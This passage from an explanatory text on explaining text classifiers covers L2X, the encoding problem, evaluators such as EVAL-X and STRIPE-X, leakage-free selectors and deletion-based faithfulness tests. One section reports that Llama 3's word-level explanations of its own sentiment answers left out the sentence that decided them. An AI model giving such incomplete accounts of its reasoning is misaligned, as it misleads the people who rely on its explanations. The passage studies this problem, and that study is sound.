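3. L2X turns the scores into noisy weights and multiplies each word's numerical representation by its weight, which almost erases most of the words.
4. The predictor receives what is left and estimates the classifier's probabilities.
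5. The training procedure adjusts the selector and the predictor together to bring the estimate closer.

L2X measures how closely the predictor matches the classifier by multiplying the classifier's probability for each label by the logarithm of the predictor's probability, then summing over the labels. If the classifier gives "negative" 0.98 and the predictor gives it 0.90, the result is −0.15. If the predictor reaches only 0.50, the result is −0.69, and training pushes the selector towards more useful words.

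During training, L2X runs the classifier only on complete documents, so it avoids the broken sentences that LIME depends on. But the selected words only have to help the predictor, which is a different network from the classifier. Because the selector and predictor are trained together, the selector can even convey the label through its choice of words, a failure known as encoding.

### One pass instead of thousands of queries

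After training, L2X discards the predictor and the noise. The selector scores the words of a new document in a single pass and returns the k highest-scoring ones, without querying the classifier.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, found that L2X took 6.9 minutes on a film-review classifier and LIME took 551. On news articles, L2X took 22 minutes and LIME took 137. Whether training saves time overall depends on how many explanations someone needs and which method they would otherwise use. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports that an image explainer, which took about 4.5 hours to train on four graphics processors, made up that time after about 1,200 to 19,200 explanations, depending on which slower method it replaced.

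Trained explainers are still used, with different training targets. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a slow method to compute Shapley values for a set of training texts, then trains a BERT-based network to predict them for new texts. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) trains a separate network that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) for every possible label. *Learning to Explain* (2026), which shares its main title with the L2X paper, also gets word scores from a small trained network, but that network takes the classifier's attention weights as input, so it is not an outside-in method.

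L2X gives up some faithfulness for speed. Unlike LIME, its selector relies on patterns from its training collection and never receives the classifier's output for the new document. If the classifier reacts to an unusual review in an unusual way, nothing in the selector's input shows this. If the owner updates the classifier, the selector will keep explaining the old version until someone retrains the selector.

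### Ten words from a film review

Chen and colleagues tried L2X on a convolutional network that classified film reviews from IMDB. The network looked for patterns in runs of three words and kept only the strongest response to each pattern, wherever in the review it occurred. It labeled 90 per cent of test reviews correctly. L2X selected ten words from each review, or about 4 per cent of the average review's 231 words.

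To test the selections, the researchers replaced all the unselected words with zeros and ran the result through the original classifier. It gave the same label as it had for the full review in 90.8 per cent of cases, a measure they call post-hoc accuracy. This measure has an important advantage over the training objective because it uses the classifier itself instead of the predictor. If L2X had selected a director's name that the classifier ignored, the name would not have helped to reproduce the original label.

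A preprint of the paper gives a lower figure for L2X, 86.8 per cent, but compares L2X with other methods on the same task. "Saliency" and "Taylor" are gradient methods. The last column gives the share of reviews for which people inferred the classifier's label from the ten words alone.

| Method | Classifier keeps its label | People infer its label |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 86.8% | 80.4% |
| Taylor | 84.4% | 76.6% |
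| Saliency | 83.9% | 69.6% |
| SHAP | 70.2% | 59.2% |
| LIME | 67.6% | 56.0% |

In Vo and colleagues' comparison, which used a different classifier, L2X scored 84.8 per cent on the first measure and LIME scored 79.0. L2X again scored higher than LIME, but the size of its lead differed greatly between comparisons.

Post-hoc accuracy is a coarse test of sufficiency because it measures only whether the label changes, not how far the score falls. A review whose score drops from 0.98 to 0.51 counts as a complete success, even though its sufficiency is a poor 0.47.

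The zeros also make the test inputs unfamiliar to the classifier. It takes exactly 400 words, so the researchers cut longer reviews and padded shorter ones with zeros. In training it saw many zeros around continuous text, but not between ten scattered words. Jethani and colleagues object to tests on such unfamiliar inputs. Their objection may be weaker for this network than for others because it keeps the strongest response to each pattern, so one striking phrase can count for as much among zeros as in a full review.

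A more serious problem is that ten words can be enough to produce a label without being the reason for it. Vo and colleagues designed a method, AIM, which does learn from the classifier's responses to masked reviews. The classifier gave AIM's ten words the same label as the full review for 99.6 per cent of film reviews. But AIM can also select words for a label of the user's choice. When the researchers requested words for one label, the classifier gave the selected words that label for 98.1 per cent of reviews. For the other label, the figure was 99.0 per cent, and the two sets of words hardly overlapped. So at least 97 per cent of reviews contained ten words that the classifier labelled positive and ten that it labelled negative, although it had given the full review only one of those labels.

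High post-hoc accuracy does not show that the classifier ignored the other 221 words of an average review, either. Vo and colleagues also deleted the selected words and kept the rest. Deleting L2X's ten words lowered the log-odds of the original label by 2.92 on average. That drop would take a review's score from 0.98 to 0.73, and the classifier would keep its label. Deleting AIM's ten words lowered the log-odds by 7.53 on average, which would take the same review to 0.03. L2X had evidently left out many words that the classifier could use.

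### What people made of the ten words

Chen and colleagues also showed the ten words to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to infer the review's sentiment. They averaged several workers' answers for each of 500 reviews. The averaged answer matched the classifier's label for 84.4 per cent of the reviews, slightly above the 83.3 per cent reported for people who read full reviews.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that ten words served readers as well as the whole text. The 83.3 per cent comes from *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which studies how small changes to a text can fool a classifier. It is the rate at which the majority of three workers agreed with the correct label, not with the classifier's. The 200 reviews were also ones on which the attack had succeeded, and a review whose classification flips when someone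 changes two words is probably less clear-cut than most. A later version of the paper reports that people scored 89.0 per cent on randomly sampled reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly.

Another difficulty is that some sets of ten words seemed neutral to readers. Chen and colleagues put these reviews in neither class when computing accuracy, and they don't give the number. That number can change how methods rank. Vo and colleagues ran a similar test with 30 students and 50 reviews, leaving out the neutral answers. L2X scored 83.0 per cent and LIME 84.1. But the students had judged 12 per cent of L2X's selections neutral and 19 per cent of LIME's. Counting those as failures would reverse the order, with roughly 73 per cent for L2X and 68 for LIME.

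Even a clean result would be stronger evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues assume that the key words express an attitude towards the film, so a person can infer the sentiment from them. This favours words like "boring" and "superb" over an actor's name that the classifier had relied on. However, the test compares people's answers with the classifier's label instead of the correct one, so words selected for a wrong decision get credit only if they lead readers to the same wrong answer.

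### One sentence, or a different number of words

In a second experiment, L2X selected one sentence from each review to explain a recurrent network that processes the words of each sentence and then the sequence of sentences. This classifier was also about 90 per cent accurate, and the reviews averaged 10.7 sentences. When it saw only the selected sentence, the classifier kept its label for 84.9 per cent of reviews according to the paper's table, or 84.4 per cent according to the text. The table is probably right, since the preprint also has 84.9, and the 84.4 may have been copied by mistake from the human result for ten words. According to the preprint, people who read the selected sentence agreed with the classifier 77.4 per cent of the time.

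A whole sentence keeps "not" together with "good", but it also brings in words that may have had no effect. The user has to choose the format before training, as with k, and this choice can change which words appear important. Vo and colleagues trained separate selectors for 5, 10 and 20 words. On film reviews, the classifier kept its label in 83.4, 84.8 and 84.1 per cent of cases respectively, so going from ten words to twenty did not help. The longer lists sometimes included padding, which has no content.

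The lists were not even consistent with one another. For an enthusiastic review of the dance show *Riverdance*, the five-word selector chose "loved", "favourite", "energetic", "brilliant" and "amazing". The ten-word selector left out "amazing" but included "moment" and "butler", the surname of one of the dancers. "Amazing" returned in ninth place on the list of twenty. The classifier and the review were the same each time, so the number of words the user requested cannot have changed how much "amazing" contributed to the decision.

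## Selectors that give away the answer by their choice of words

Suppose a selector can show a predictor only one word from each film review, and it shows "the" from every positive review and "a" from every negative one. Nearly all reviews contain both words, and neither carries any sentiment. If the predictor is trained together with the selector, as in L2X, it learns to link "the" with positive reviews and "a" with negative ones, and then labels every review correctly. The rationale gets a perfect score in training, but a reader can't learn from it why a review is positive or negative.

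The selector can do this because it reads the whole review before it chooses. It recognises the sentiment from words such as "superb" and "boring", then conveys the result to the predictor through its choice of word. This is encoding, where the information about the label lies in which words the selector picks rather than in what they mean. A longer rationale leaves even more room for encoding. Choosing ten words from an average IMDB review can carry about 56 bits of information, and a "positive" or "negative" label needs only one.

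### Recognising digits from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. They trained L2X on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, and allowed the selector only one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor identified the right digit 96.0 per cent of the time, almost as often as a network that saw whole images (97.8 per cent). The brightness of one pixel cannot separate ten digits, so the selector had recognised the digit and picked a pixel whose position encoded it.

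The networks in this experiment learned to predict the correct digits. The same thing can happen when networks learn to predict an existing classifier's outputs instead, in order to explain that classifier.

Jethani and colleagues also proved that the training objective itself can favor encoding. Their proof covers methods that train the selector and predictor together, reward accurate predictions and penalize selecting more features. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution under this objective selects at most one feature per input. The selector can reserve a different feature for each class, so the predictor can identify the class from which feature was selected. Selecting more features would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. Digit images with ten classes and 784 pixels easily meet the condition on the number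 of classes, as do texts with two labels and hundreds of words.

In a more general version, which covers uncertain labels, each combination of selected features can stand for a different probability, such as "70 per cent positive" or "90 per cent positive". L2X selects a fixed number of features instead of using a penalty, but Jethani and colleagues argue that it also encodes labels if the user sets that number as low as accurate prediction allows. In practice, training may fall short of the best solution. INVASE, a similar method that does use a penalty, selected much the same pixels for every digit, apparently because it optimised poorly.

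### Features that decide which other features matter

A selector can also encode while showing only relevant features. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, doctors test the blood of patients with chest pain for troponin, a sign of heart injury. If the level is abnormal, a heart scan helps to predict whether the patient will survive. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can show the scan for patients with an abnormal level and the X-ray for the rest, without showing the level itself. The predictor doesn't need the level, because the kind of image it receives reveals whether the level was abnormal. Jethani and colleagues prove that when a label comes from a tree of such decisions, the best solution under joint training leaves out every feature that only determines which branch to follow.

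Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets in which the sign of one number determined which other numbers affected the label. A complete explanation would always include that number. L2X included it for 24, 31 and 62 per cent of inputs, and INVASE for 41, 47 and 38 per cent. The proof implies that these figures should be zero. The researchers attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed quota, which left it with spare places to fill. A reader would find this omission much harder to notice than "the" and "a", because everything in the rationale does affect the label.

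### A judge that never learns the code

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues score rationales with a separate network called EVAL-X. They train it to predict the label from inputs in which they have hidden each feature with probability one half. Because they hide features at random, the pattern of missing features carries no information about the label. If EVAL-X learned this task perfectly, it would give the probability of each label based only on the content of the visible features.

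Such a judge would score the "the/a" selector at chance. During the judge's training, "the" is left in positive reviews as often as in negative ones, so "the" alone is not evidence for either label. If half the reviews are positive, the judge will be right half the time.

Training a new judge on the selected words, as some tests do, would not expose the code. The new judge's training data, like the predictor's, would contain "the" only with positive labels and "a" only with negative ones, so it too would reach 100 per cent.

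REAL-X uses the same idea to train a selector. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, while the selector learns to pick a small set of features from which that predictor can do well. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so the two cannot settle on a code. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly. The results for handwritten digits were:

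| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the EVAL-X judge |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The judge did little better than chance with L2X's pixels. The pattern was similar for chest X-rays, which the networks classified as showing a normal or an enlarged heart. All four methods' own predictors were 74 to 75 per cent accurate, but the judge reached 70.3 per cent with REAL-X's selections and only 52 to 54 per cent with the others. On the artificial datasets, REAL-X always included the deciding number, although it also selected more irrelevant features. On one dataset, 10.7 per cent of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE.

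EVAL-X is less reliable for short rationales. Hiding half the features leaves about 115 words of a 231-word review, so the judge's training would almost never include inputs of only ten words. Its score for ten words would depend on how accurate it is on unfamiliar inputs, which is the problem random masking was meant to solve. The conclusion about L2X's single pixel still holds, since no judge could identify a digit from one pixel's brightness, but a small difference between two methods' scores could be due to the judge rather than the methods.

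A good EVAL-X score also doesn't show that the classifier relied on the selected words. Its judge, like L2X's predictor, can learn to use a director's name that the classifier doesn't use.

### Leaving nothing useful behind

Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, look at the words the selector leaves out. They call encoding a "combinatorial shortcut" and imagine a selector that hides the first half of the input in positive cases and the second half in negative ones. If a rationale contained the words that matter, they reason, the rest of the review should reveal little about the classifier's output. They therefore add a third network, an adversary, which tries to predict the classifier's output from the unselected words. The selector learns to help the predictor and hinder the adversary:

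maximise I(selected words; output) − I(unselected words; output)

The "the/a" selector scores poorly under this objective because it leaves every word of praise or complaint for the adversary. For the invented review with "awful" and "terrible", the objective favours selecting both, since the adversary could predict the label from either word if it were left unselected.

Liang and colleagues selected ten words from each IMDB film review to explain a convolutional classifier that was 88.6 per cent accurate. They checked the selected words with the classifier and with new networks, trained either on those words or on the remaining ones. They also trained a version of their method without the adversary.

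| How often the original label survives | L2X | Full method | Without adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier sees only the ten words | 89.2% | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| Classifier sees only the other words | 82.9% | 59.1% | 97.6% |
| New network sees only the ten words | 89.1% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| New network sees only the other words | 83.8% | 81.8% | 94.4% |

The last column is strong evidence of encoding in real text. Without the adversary, the selector picked words that the classifier hardly needed, since deleting them changed its label for only 2.4 per cent of reviews. Yet a network trained on those words could recover the label almost every time. L2X shows no such gap, so it probably wasn't encoding much in these reviews, even though it did with single pixels. The difference may arise because Liang and colleagues' selector, unlike L2X's, receives the classifier's output as well as the review,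 so it can pass on the label without working it out.

That extra input also makes the 98.5 per cent less impressive. A selector that receives the label can pick words that support it, and Vo and colleagues found ten supporting words for either label in nearly every film review. When Liang and colleagues withheld the classifier's output from the selector, the figure fell to 92.5 per cent. The adversary didn't really fail either, because a new network could still recover the label from the unselected words for 81.8 per cent of reviews, only slightly less often than with L2X. This suggests that most reviews contain far more evidence than a selector can remove by taking out ten words.

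### Words that support only one label

LIME and SHAP have no jointly trained predictor, but they can leak information in another way because they score words for one chosen category. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls this label leakage. In one of its examples, a hospital discharge summary contains the words "denies chest pain", and a model predicts a 55 per cent chance of readmission. An explanation of why the patient might return could include "chest pain" but leave out "denies". Based on the selected words alone, the chance might appear to be 80 per cent.

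The misleading rationale would have a sufficiency score of 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25. Because lower scores count as better, it would rank above a rationale that reproduced the original 55 per cent exactly.

The problem is worst when someone asks for an explanation of the correct label, which the classifier does not receive. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove that the selected words can then predict that label better than the complete text does, but that this cannot happen on average if the explanation method has no access to the correct label. Explaining the classifier's own prediction therefore avoids this leak, but they also prove that the selected words can still make the predicted label look more likely than it is. A doctor who reads only the highlighted passages may miss the evidence against the predicted label.

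They propose "distribution-aware" methods, which favor words that keep the probabilities of all the labels close to their values for the full text. One of these, SHAP-KL, calculates Shapley values from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For the discharge summary, this method would favor keeping "denies".

A comparison of ten methods on medical data used a judge model trained on randomly masked inputs. It gradually revealed each method's highest-ranked features and averaged the judge's log probability for the correct label, so scores closer to zero are better. Distribution-aware methods did best on heart recordings and retinal images. On discharge summaries, the only text dataset, LIME scored −0.614 and SHAP-KL −0.618, a difference well within the margin of error. The accompanying theory shows that the best possible method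 by this measure is distribution-aware, but SHAP-KL does not optimise the measure directly. Users may also want an explanation for a single label, for example when a developer asks which words make a message look more like spam.

### A test for encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers all these codes. A selector encodes if, for some of its rationales,

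P(label | these words are present) ≠ P(label | these words are present and the selector chose them)

The probability of a positive label stays at 0.5 when we know that a review contains "the", but rises to 1 when we know that the selector chose "the". The label and the act of selection are therefore conditionally dependent given the content of the rationale. If they are conditionally independent, the rationale contains all the informative inputs that influenced the selection, a property that Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get".

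Their definition also applies to rationales that look sensible. Suppose a review calls the film "not great" and the reviewer's day "terrible". A selector could infer from "not great" that the review is negative but select "terrible", because that word more often signals a negative review. The original classifier would probably also label "terrible" alone as negative, so post-hoc accuracy would not reveal that the word describes the reviewer's day.

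A small example shows how encoding can get past EVAL-X. The input is three fair coin flips, a, b and c. The label matches a with probability 0.9 if c is heads, and matches b with probability 0.9 if c is tails. A selector limited to one coin shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails. If it shows that a is heads, the probability that the label is also heads is 0.7 given the value of a alone. The selector is encoding because its choice of a also reveals that c is heads, which raises the probability to 0.9.

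EVAL-X gives this selector an average log-probability of −0.44. A selector that always shows c doesn't encode, but it scores only −0.69, the same as guessing. Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible EVAL-X score always belongs to a rationale without encoding, a property they call weak detection. Here that rationale would show c together with the relevant coin. A limit of one coin rules it out, and the best score then goes to a selector that encodes. This is a serious limitation because people usually ask for short explanations.

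Tests that examine the unselected inputs also fail here. Without the relevant coin, the other two carry no information about the label, so the selection is perfect by that standard. Puli and colleagues prove this for ROAR and FRESH, two tests that retrain a model. The same reasoning applies to Liang and colleagues' adversary, which would have no information about the label to use.

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

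STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average information that the act of selection adds about the label)

The added information is zero only when there is no encoding. With a large enough α, every rationale without encoding scores higher than every rationale with it, a property called strong detection. α is set to 20 throughout.

The images used to compare the scores each combined two coloured patches with two animal pictures. The colour determined whether the label depended on the upper or the lower animal. Higher scores are better in every column, and guessing would score −0.69 on EVAL-X and STRIPE-X.

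| What the selector shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the relevant animal | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best predicts the label | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, as a code | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

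ROAR gave two of the three encoding selectors the same score as the ideal selector. EVAL-X ranked those two below the ideal selector but above the one that always shows the lower animal. Only STRIPE-X ranked all three encoding selectors below the two that don't encode.

REAL-X's selections also encoded the answer when Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch. For every image, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour. In an earlier experiment by Jethani and colleagues, REAL-X always included the deciding feature, but it could select as many features as it needed.

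A practical weakness of STRIPE-X is that other neural networks have to estimate both of its terms. A large α magnifies any error in the penalty, so a faulty estimate can give a bad score to a rationale that doesn't encode the answer. Explanations drawn from the classifier's internals can encode the answer too. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention-based model in which the input with the highest attention weight is an encoding explanation.

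### A language model that left out the deciding sentence

Puli and colleagues then looked for encoding in explanations written by Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They generated 10,000 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", and followed each with a sentence that was either a confirmation ("that is it") or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and for the words that explained its answer.

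Llama 3 selected "hollow" when the second sentence confirmed the first, and "resplendent" when it reversed the adjectives. Like the troponin level, the second sentence therefore determined which other word mattered but was not included in the explanation. The same happened in more than 70 per cent of the data.

On the 8,136 reviews with the five most common selection patterns, the explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.497 and an estimated 0.114 of added information. With α = 20, this gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. The size of the gap depends on α, but any value above about 1.7 would have put the score below the threshold. The direct count of missing sentences is more convincing because it doesn't depend on α or on another network's estimates.

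The prompt may have contributed to the omissions, because it required Llama 3 to include all the words it had looked at but also to select as few words as possible. A model that gave more weight to brevity would drop the second sentence. The instruction to be complete did not prevent encoding, but the experiment used only one prompt and one artificial type of review.

### Selecting without seeing the rest

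Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, ask what a selector must do to make leakage impossible. They want the selection to reveal neither information about the label nor the values of hidden features. Even an empty selection can reveal hidden values. If a selector shows nothing only when two numbers are both 0, a reader who sees an empty selection knows both numbers.

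The paper proves that a selector is free of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. Changing an unselected word must therefore leave the probability of that selection the same. L2X does not meet this condition, because its selector reads the whole document before choosing.

SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion) starts with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector uses only the features already revealed to choose whether to stop or which features to reveal next. Once revealed, a feature stays visible. A feature that is still hidden at the end therefore cannot have influenced the selector's choices.

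The drawback is that SUWR must choose its first feature without seeing any of the input, so it has to start with the same feature for every input or draw it from the same probabilities. If the features of a review are its word positions, SUWR might have to begin with the seventeenth word of every review. If the features are yes-or-no questions about which vocabulary words appear, it could begin by checking for "awful", which makes more sense for sentiment. But it would then have to show the answer to that question even when the word was absent.

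Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods on a problem with ten binary features, small enough to calculate closely the best performance any selector could reach without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network with built-in feature selection, all exceeded this limit, so all four must have leaked. TabNet predicted the label perfectly with two features, although the formula for the label involved all ten. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it. On separate artificial data with a deciding feature, SUWR found that feature every time and selected at least 97 per cent of the relevant features on average in each of the six settings.

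SUWR's guarantee applies to the predictor trained with it, which receives only the selected features. If that predictor imitates an existing classifier, the selection shows which features the predictor used, but the classifier may have used different ones.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training but makes the code harder to read. Most selectors replace hidden features with zeros, and a predictor can learn what a zero in a particular place means. Hide&Seek replaces them with values drawn at random from the data. If the selector chose "the" to signal a positive review, the predictor would receive it among random words that would often include "the" and "a" as well, so the code would be nearly useless. During training, Hide&Seek mixes original and random values according to each feature's weight, so a feature with a weight of 0.8 is 80 per cent original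 and 20 per cent random. This lets the selector learn through small adjustments.

On artificial data like Jethani and colleagues' datasets, Hide&Seek identified the deciding feature for 100 per cent of inputs in the median run, compared with about 51 per cent for INVASE and about 58 per cent for L2X. REAL-X also found it every time, but took 76 seconds to train and explain 10,000 examples, while Hide&Seek took 5. Hide&Seek did less well with correlated features from real credit-card records. In the three settings with a deciding feature, it found 87 to 96 per cent of the relevant features, but 28 to 39 per cent of its selections were irrelevant.

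Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, which conflicts with the results of Oosterhuis and colleagues and of Puli and colleagues. Finding the deciding feature with no limit on the number of selections is an easier test than the ones REAL-X failed.

They also argue that leakage would be impossible in an ideal version of Hide&Seek, which would select each feature completely or not at all and draw replacements that fit the selected values. Random replacement alone cannot guarantee this if the selector sees the whole input. For example, the input could be a row of fair coins unrelated to the label. The selector could keep every coin that shows heads in positive cases and every coin that shows tails in negative cases. After the other coins are flipped again, about three quarters of all the coins will show heads in positive cases and about one quarter in negative cases, so the predictor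 can still infer the label. The penalty on the number of selected features discourages this strategy, which keeps about half the coins, but does not rule it out.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR on numbers and images, and Ellinson and colleagues tested Hide&Seek on numbers, images and gene measurements. Text would be harder for Hide&Seek, because the method draws each replacement independently of the features around it. A predictor might not detect a random number in a table, but a language network could easily detect that "carburettor" does not belong in "a carburettor performance by the lead actress", and could use such mismatches to learn which words the selector had kept.

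## Testing an explanation by deleting words

Researchers usually check a word explanation by deleting words and running the classifier again. ERASER, a benchmark from DeYoung and colleagues, did much to popularize sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures that compare the classifier's scores before and after a deletion. The benchmark's seven datasets range from pairs of short sentences to full reports of clinical trials.

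The result of a single deletion depends on how many words the tester removes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore rank the words by importance, repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and average the results. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Percentages make long and short documents roughly comparable, though 5 per cent of a 16-token sentence pair is less than one token.

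The table gives the average comprehensiveness of four ways of scoring words. Higher is better, and the last column uses random scores.

| Task | Average tokens | LIME | Gradient | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a treatment in a clinical trial | 4,761 | 0.006 | 0.046 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | 3,583 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
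| Sentiment of film reviews | 774 | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Whether a text supports a claim | 327 | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| Whether an answer fits a passage | 303 | 0.213 | 0.077 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Commonsense questions | 28 | 0.223 | 0.124 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.081 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six datasets. Gradients did better on both measures for the clinical trials. Attention was often close to random, and on the sentence pairs its sufficiency was worse than random (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). The documents in the first two rows were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used a simpler network that predicted poorly. No method found words whose removal made much difference to its predictions.

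LIME has an advantage in this comparison because, like the comprehensiveness test, it deletes words and records the change in the score. A gradient reflects only very small changes to the input, so it may poorly predict the effect of deleting a word. DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and declined to favour any one of their own measures.

### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar text

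Deleting half of a review removes evidence, but it also produces a kind of text that wasn't in the classifier's training data. If the score falls, either change could be the cause.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a classifier's accuracy. Their image classifier correctly labelled 76.68 per cent of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the useful information had survived, so the original network must have failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures. A text classifier can fail for the same reason, though the figures would be different because neighbouring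 words resemble each other far less than neighbouring pixels do.

Unfamiliar inputs can also make a score too good. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the network's answer stayed the same. One network used a short paragraph to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly, with a confidence of 0.78. After the procedure had reduced the question to "did", the network gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The sufficiency of "did" is therefore 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which counts as better than the perfect score of 0.

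The reduced inputs averaged about two words in each of three tasks: answering questions about paragraphs, answering questions about images, and comparing pairs of sentences. Feng and colleagues gave people 200 examples from each task. On the paragraph questions, people scored 80.6 out of 100 with the original wording and 31.7 with the reduced wording. They only slightly preferred the reduced questions to questions with words removed at random. The researchers report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the classifier reads a single text.

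They blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a network to lower its confidence when an input makes no sense. The Tesla example has another possible explanation. The network still had the whole paragraph when its question was reduced to "did", and it may have picked the most answer-like phrase there, having made little use of the question even when it was complete. In that case, the test would correctly show that the network barely uses the question, but "did" would still be a poor explanation of its answer.

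Feng and colleagues also tried to repair the networks by training them further to give uncertain predictions on the reduced inputs, which did not lower their accuracy on ordinary inputs. Word deletion then stopped earlier, leaving an average of 5.0 words of each question about a paragraph instead of 2.3, and people's score on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?". Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

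So unfamiliar inputs can distort both measures. Almost any rationale will score well on comprehensiveness if the classifier's score drops sharply whenever words are missing, and on sufficiency if the classifier stays confident when it sees only fragments.

### Five ways to remove a word

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but reject the usual reason. For a given trained classifier, they argue, there is no doubt that removing the words caused the score to fall. Asking what the score would have been if such texts were familiar means asking about a different classifier, trained differently.

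They object instead that the explanation misleads readers about what it describes. People expect a word's importance to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. But the data contain nothing about how to treat a text full of gaps, so the classifier's response depends heavily on its designers' choices and on the random numbers used to start its training. In their example, someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder symbol. A word's measured importance is its score minus the placeholder's score. Since the placeholder never appeared in the training data, its score is largely arbitrary, and so is the measured importance of every word.

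This argument is stronger than the usual one when the question is why the classifier labelled a complete review "negative". It is weaker when someone wants to know how the classifier will treat a shortened review, because the classifier's response is then the correct answer even if it is arbitrary.

Hase and colleagues next compared five ways of removing words:

- deleting them and closing the gap, as LIME and ERASER do
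- replacing them with a placeholder symbol
- replacing their numerical representations with zeros, as L2X does
- blocking the network's attention to them, which leaves the other words in their original positions
- filling the gaps with words suggested by a language model and combining the classifier's predictions over several versions

Researchers trained ten copies each of BERT and a related network, RoBERTa, on two datasets, removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random, and recorded how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the words with the placeholder or blocked attention to them. On film-review sentences, using zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than the placeholder for BERT, and deleting the words was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa. Filling the gaps was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

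Hase and colleagues treat a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the text was more familiar to the network. This is reasonable for methods that leave only gaps, because they all remove the same words. It is less convincing for the language model's suggestions, which can add new evidence. If the model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull", the text is ordinary, but the new word can itself change the classifier's answer.

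Hase and colleagues almost eliminated the differences between removal methods by changing how the classifier is trained. In their counterfactual training, every document in a batch appears twice with the same label, once complete and once with only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its words, chosen at random. This raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points, but lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

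### Searching for the words that score best

If sufficiency and comprehensiveness define a good rationale, a computer can search for the words with the best scores. Hase and colleagues tested several search methods on six datasets, five of which are also in ERASER. The simplest, random search, tries random sets of words and keeps the best. Their own method, parallel local search, starts from ten random sets and repeatedly swaps selected words for unselected ones, keeping each swap that improves the score. They let each method run the classifier about 1,000 times per explanation, well below LIME's default.

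These are the results for classifiers with counterfactual training, in percentage points. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 27.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions | −1.6 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 |
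| Clinical trials | −14.9 | −12.7 | −20.3 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
| Checking claims | 0.4 | −1.2 | −3.7 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| Passages and answers | −5.9 | −6.0 | −9.8 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 |
| Film-review sentences | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 49.3 |

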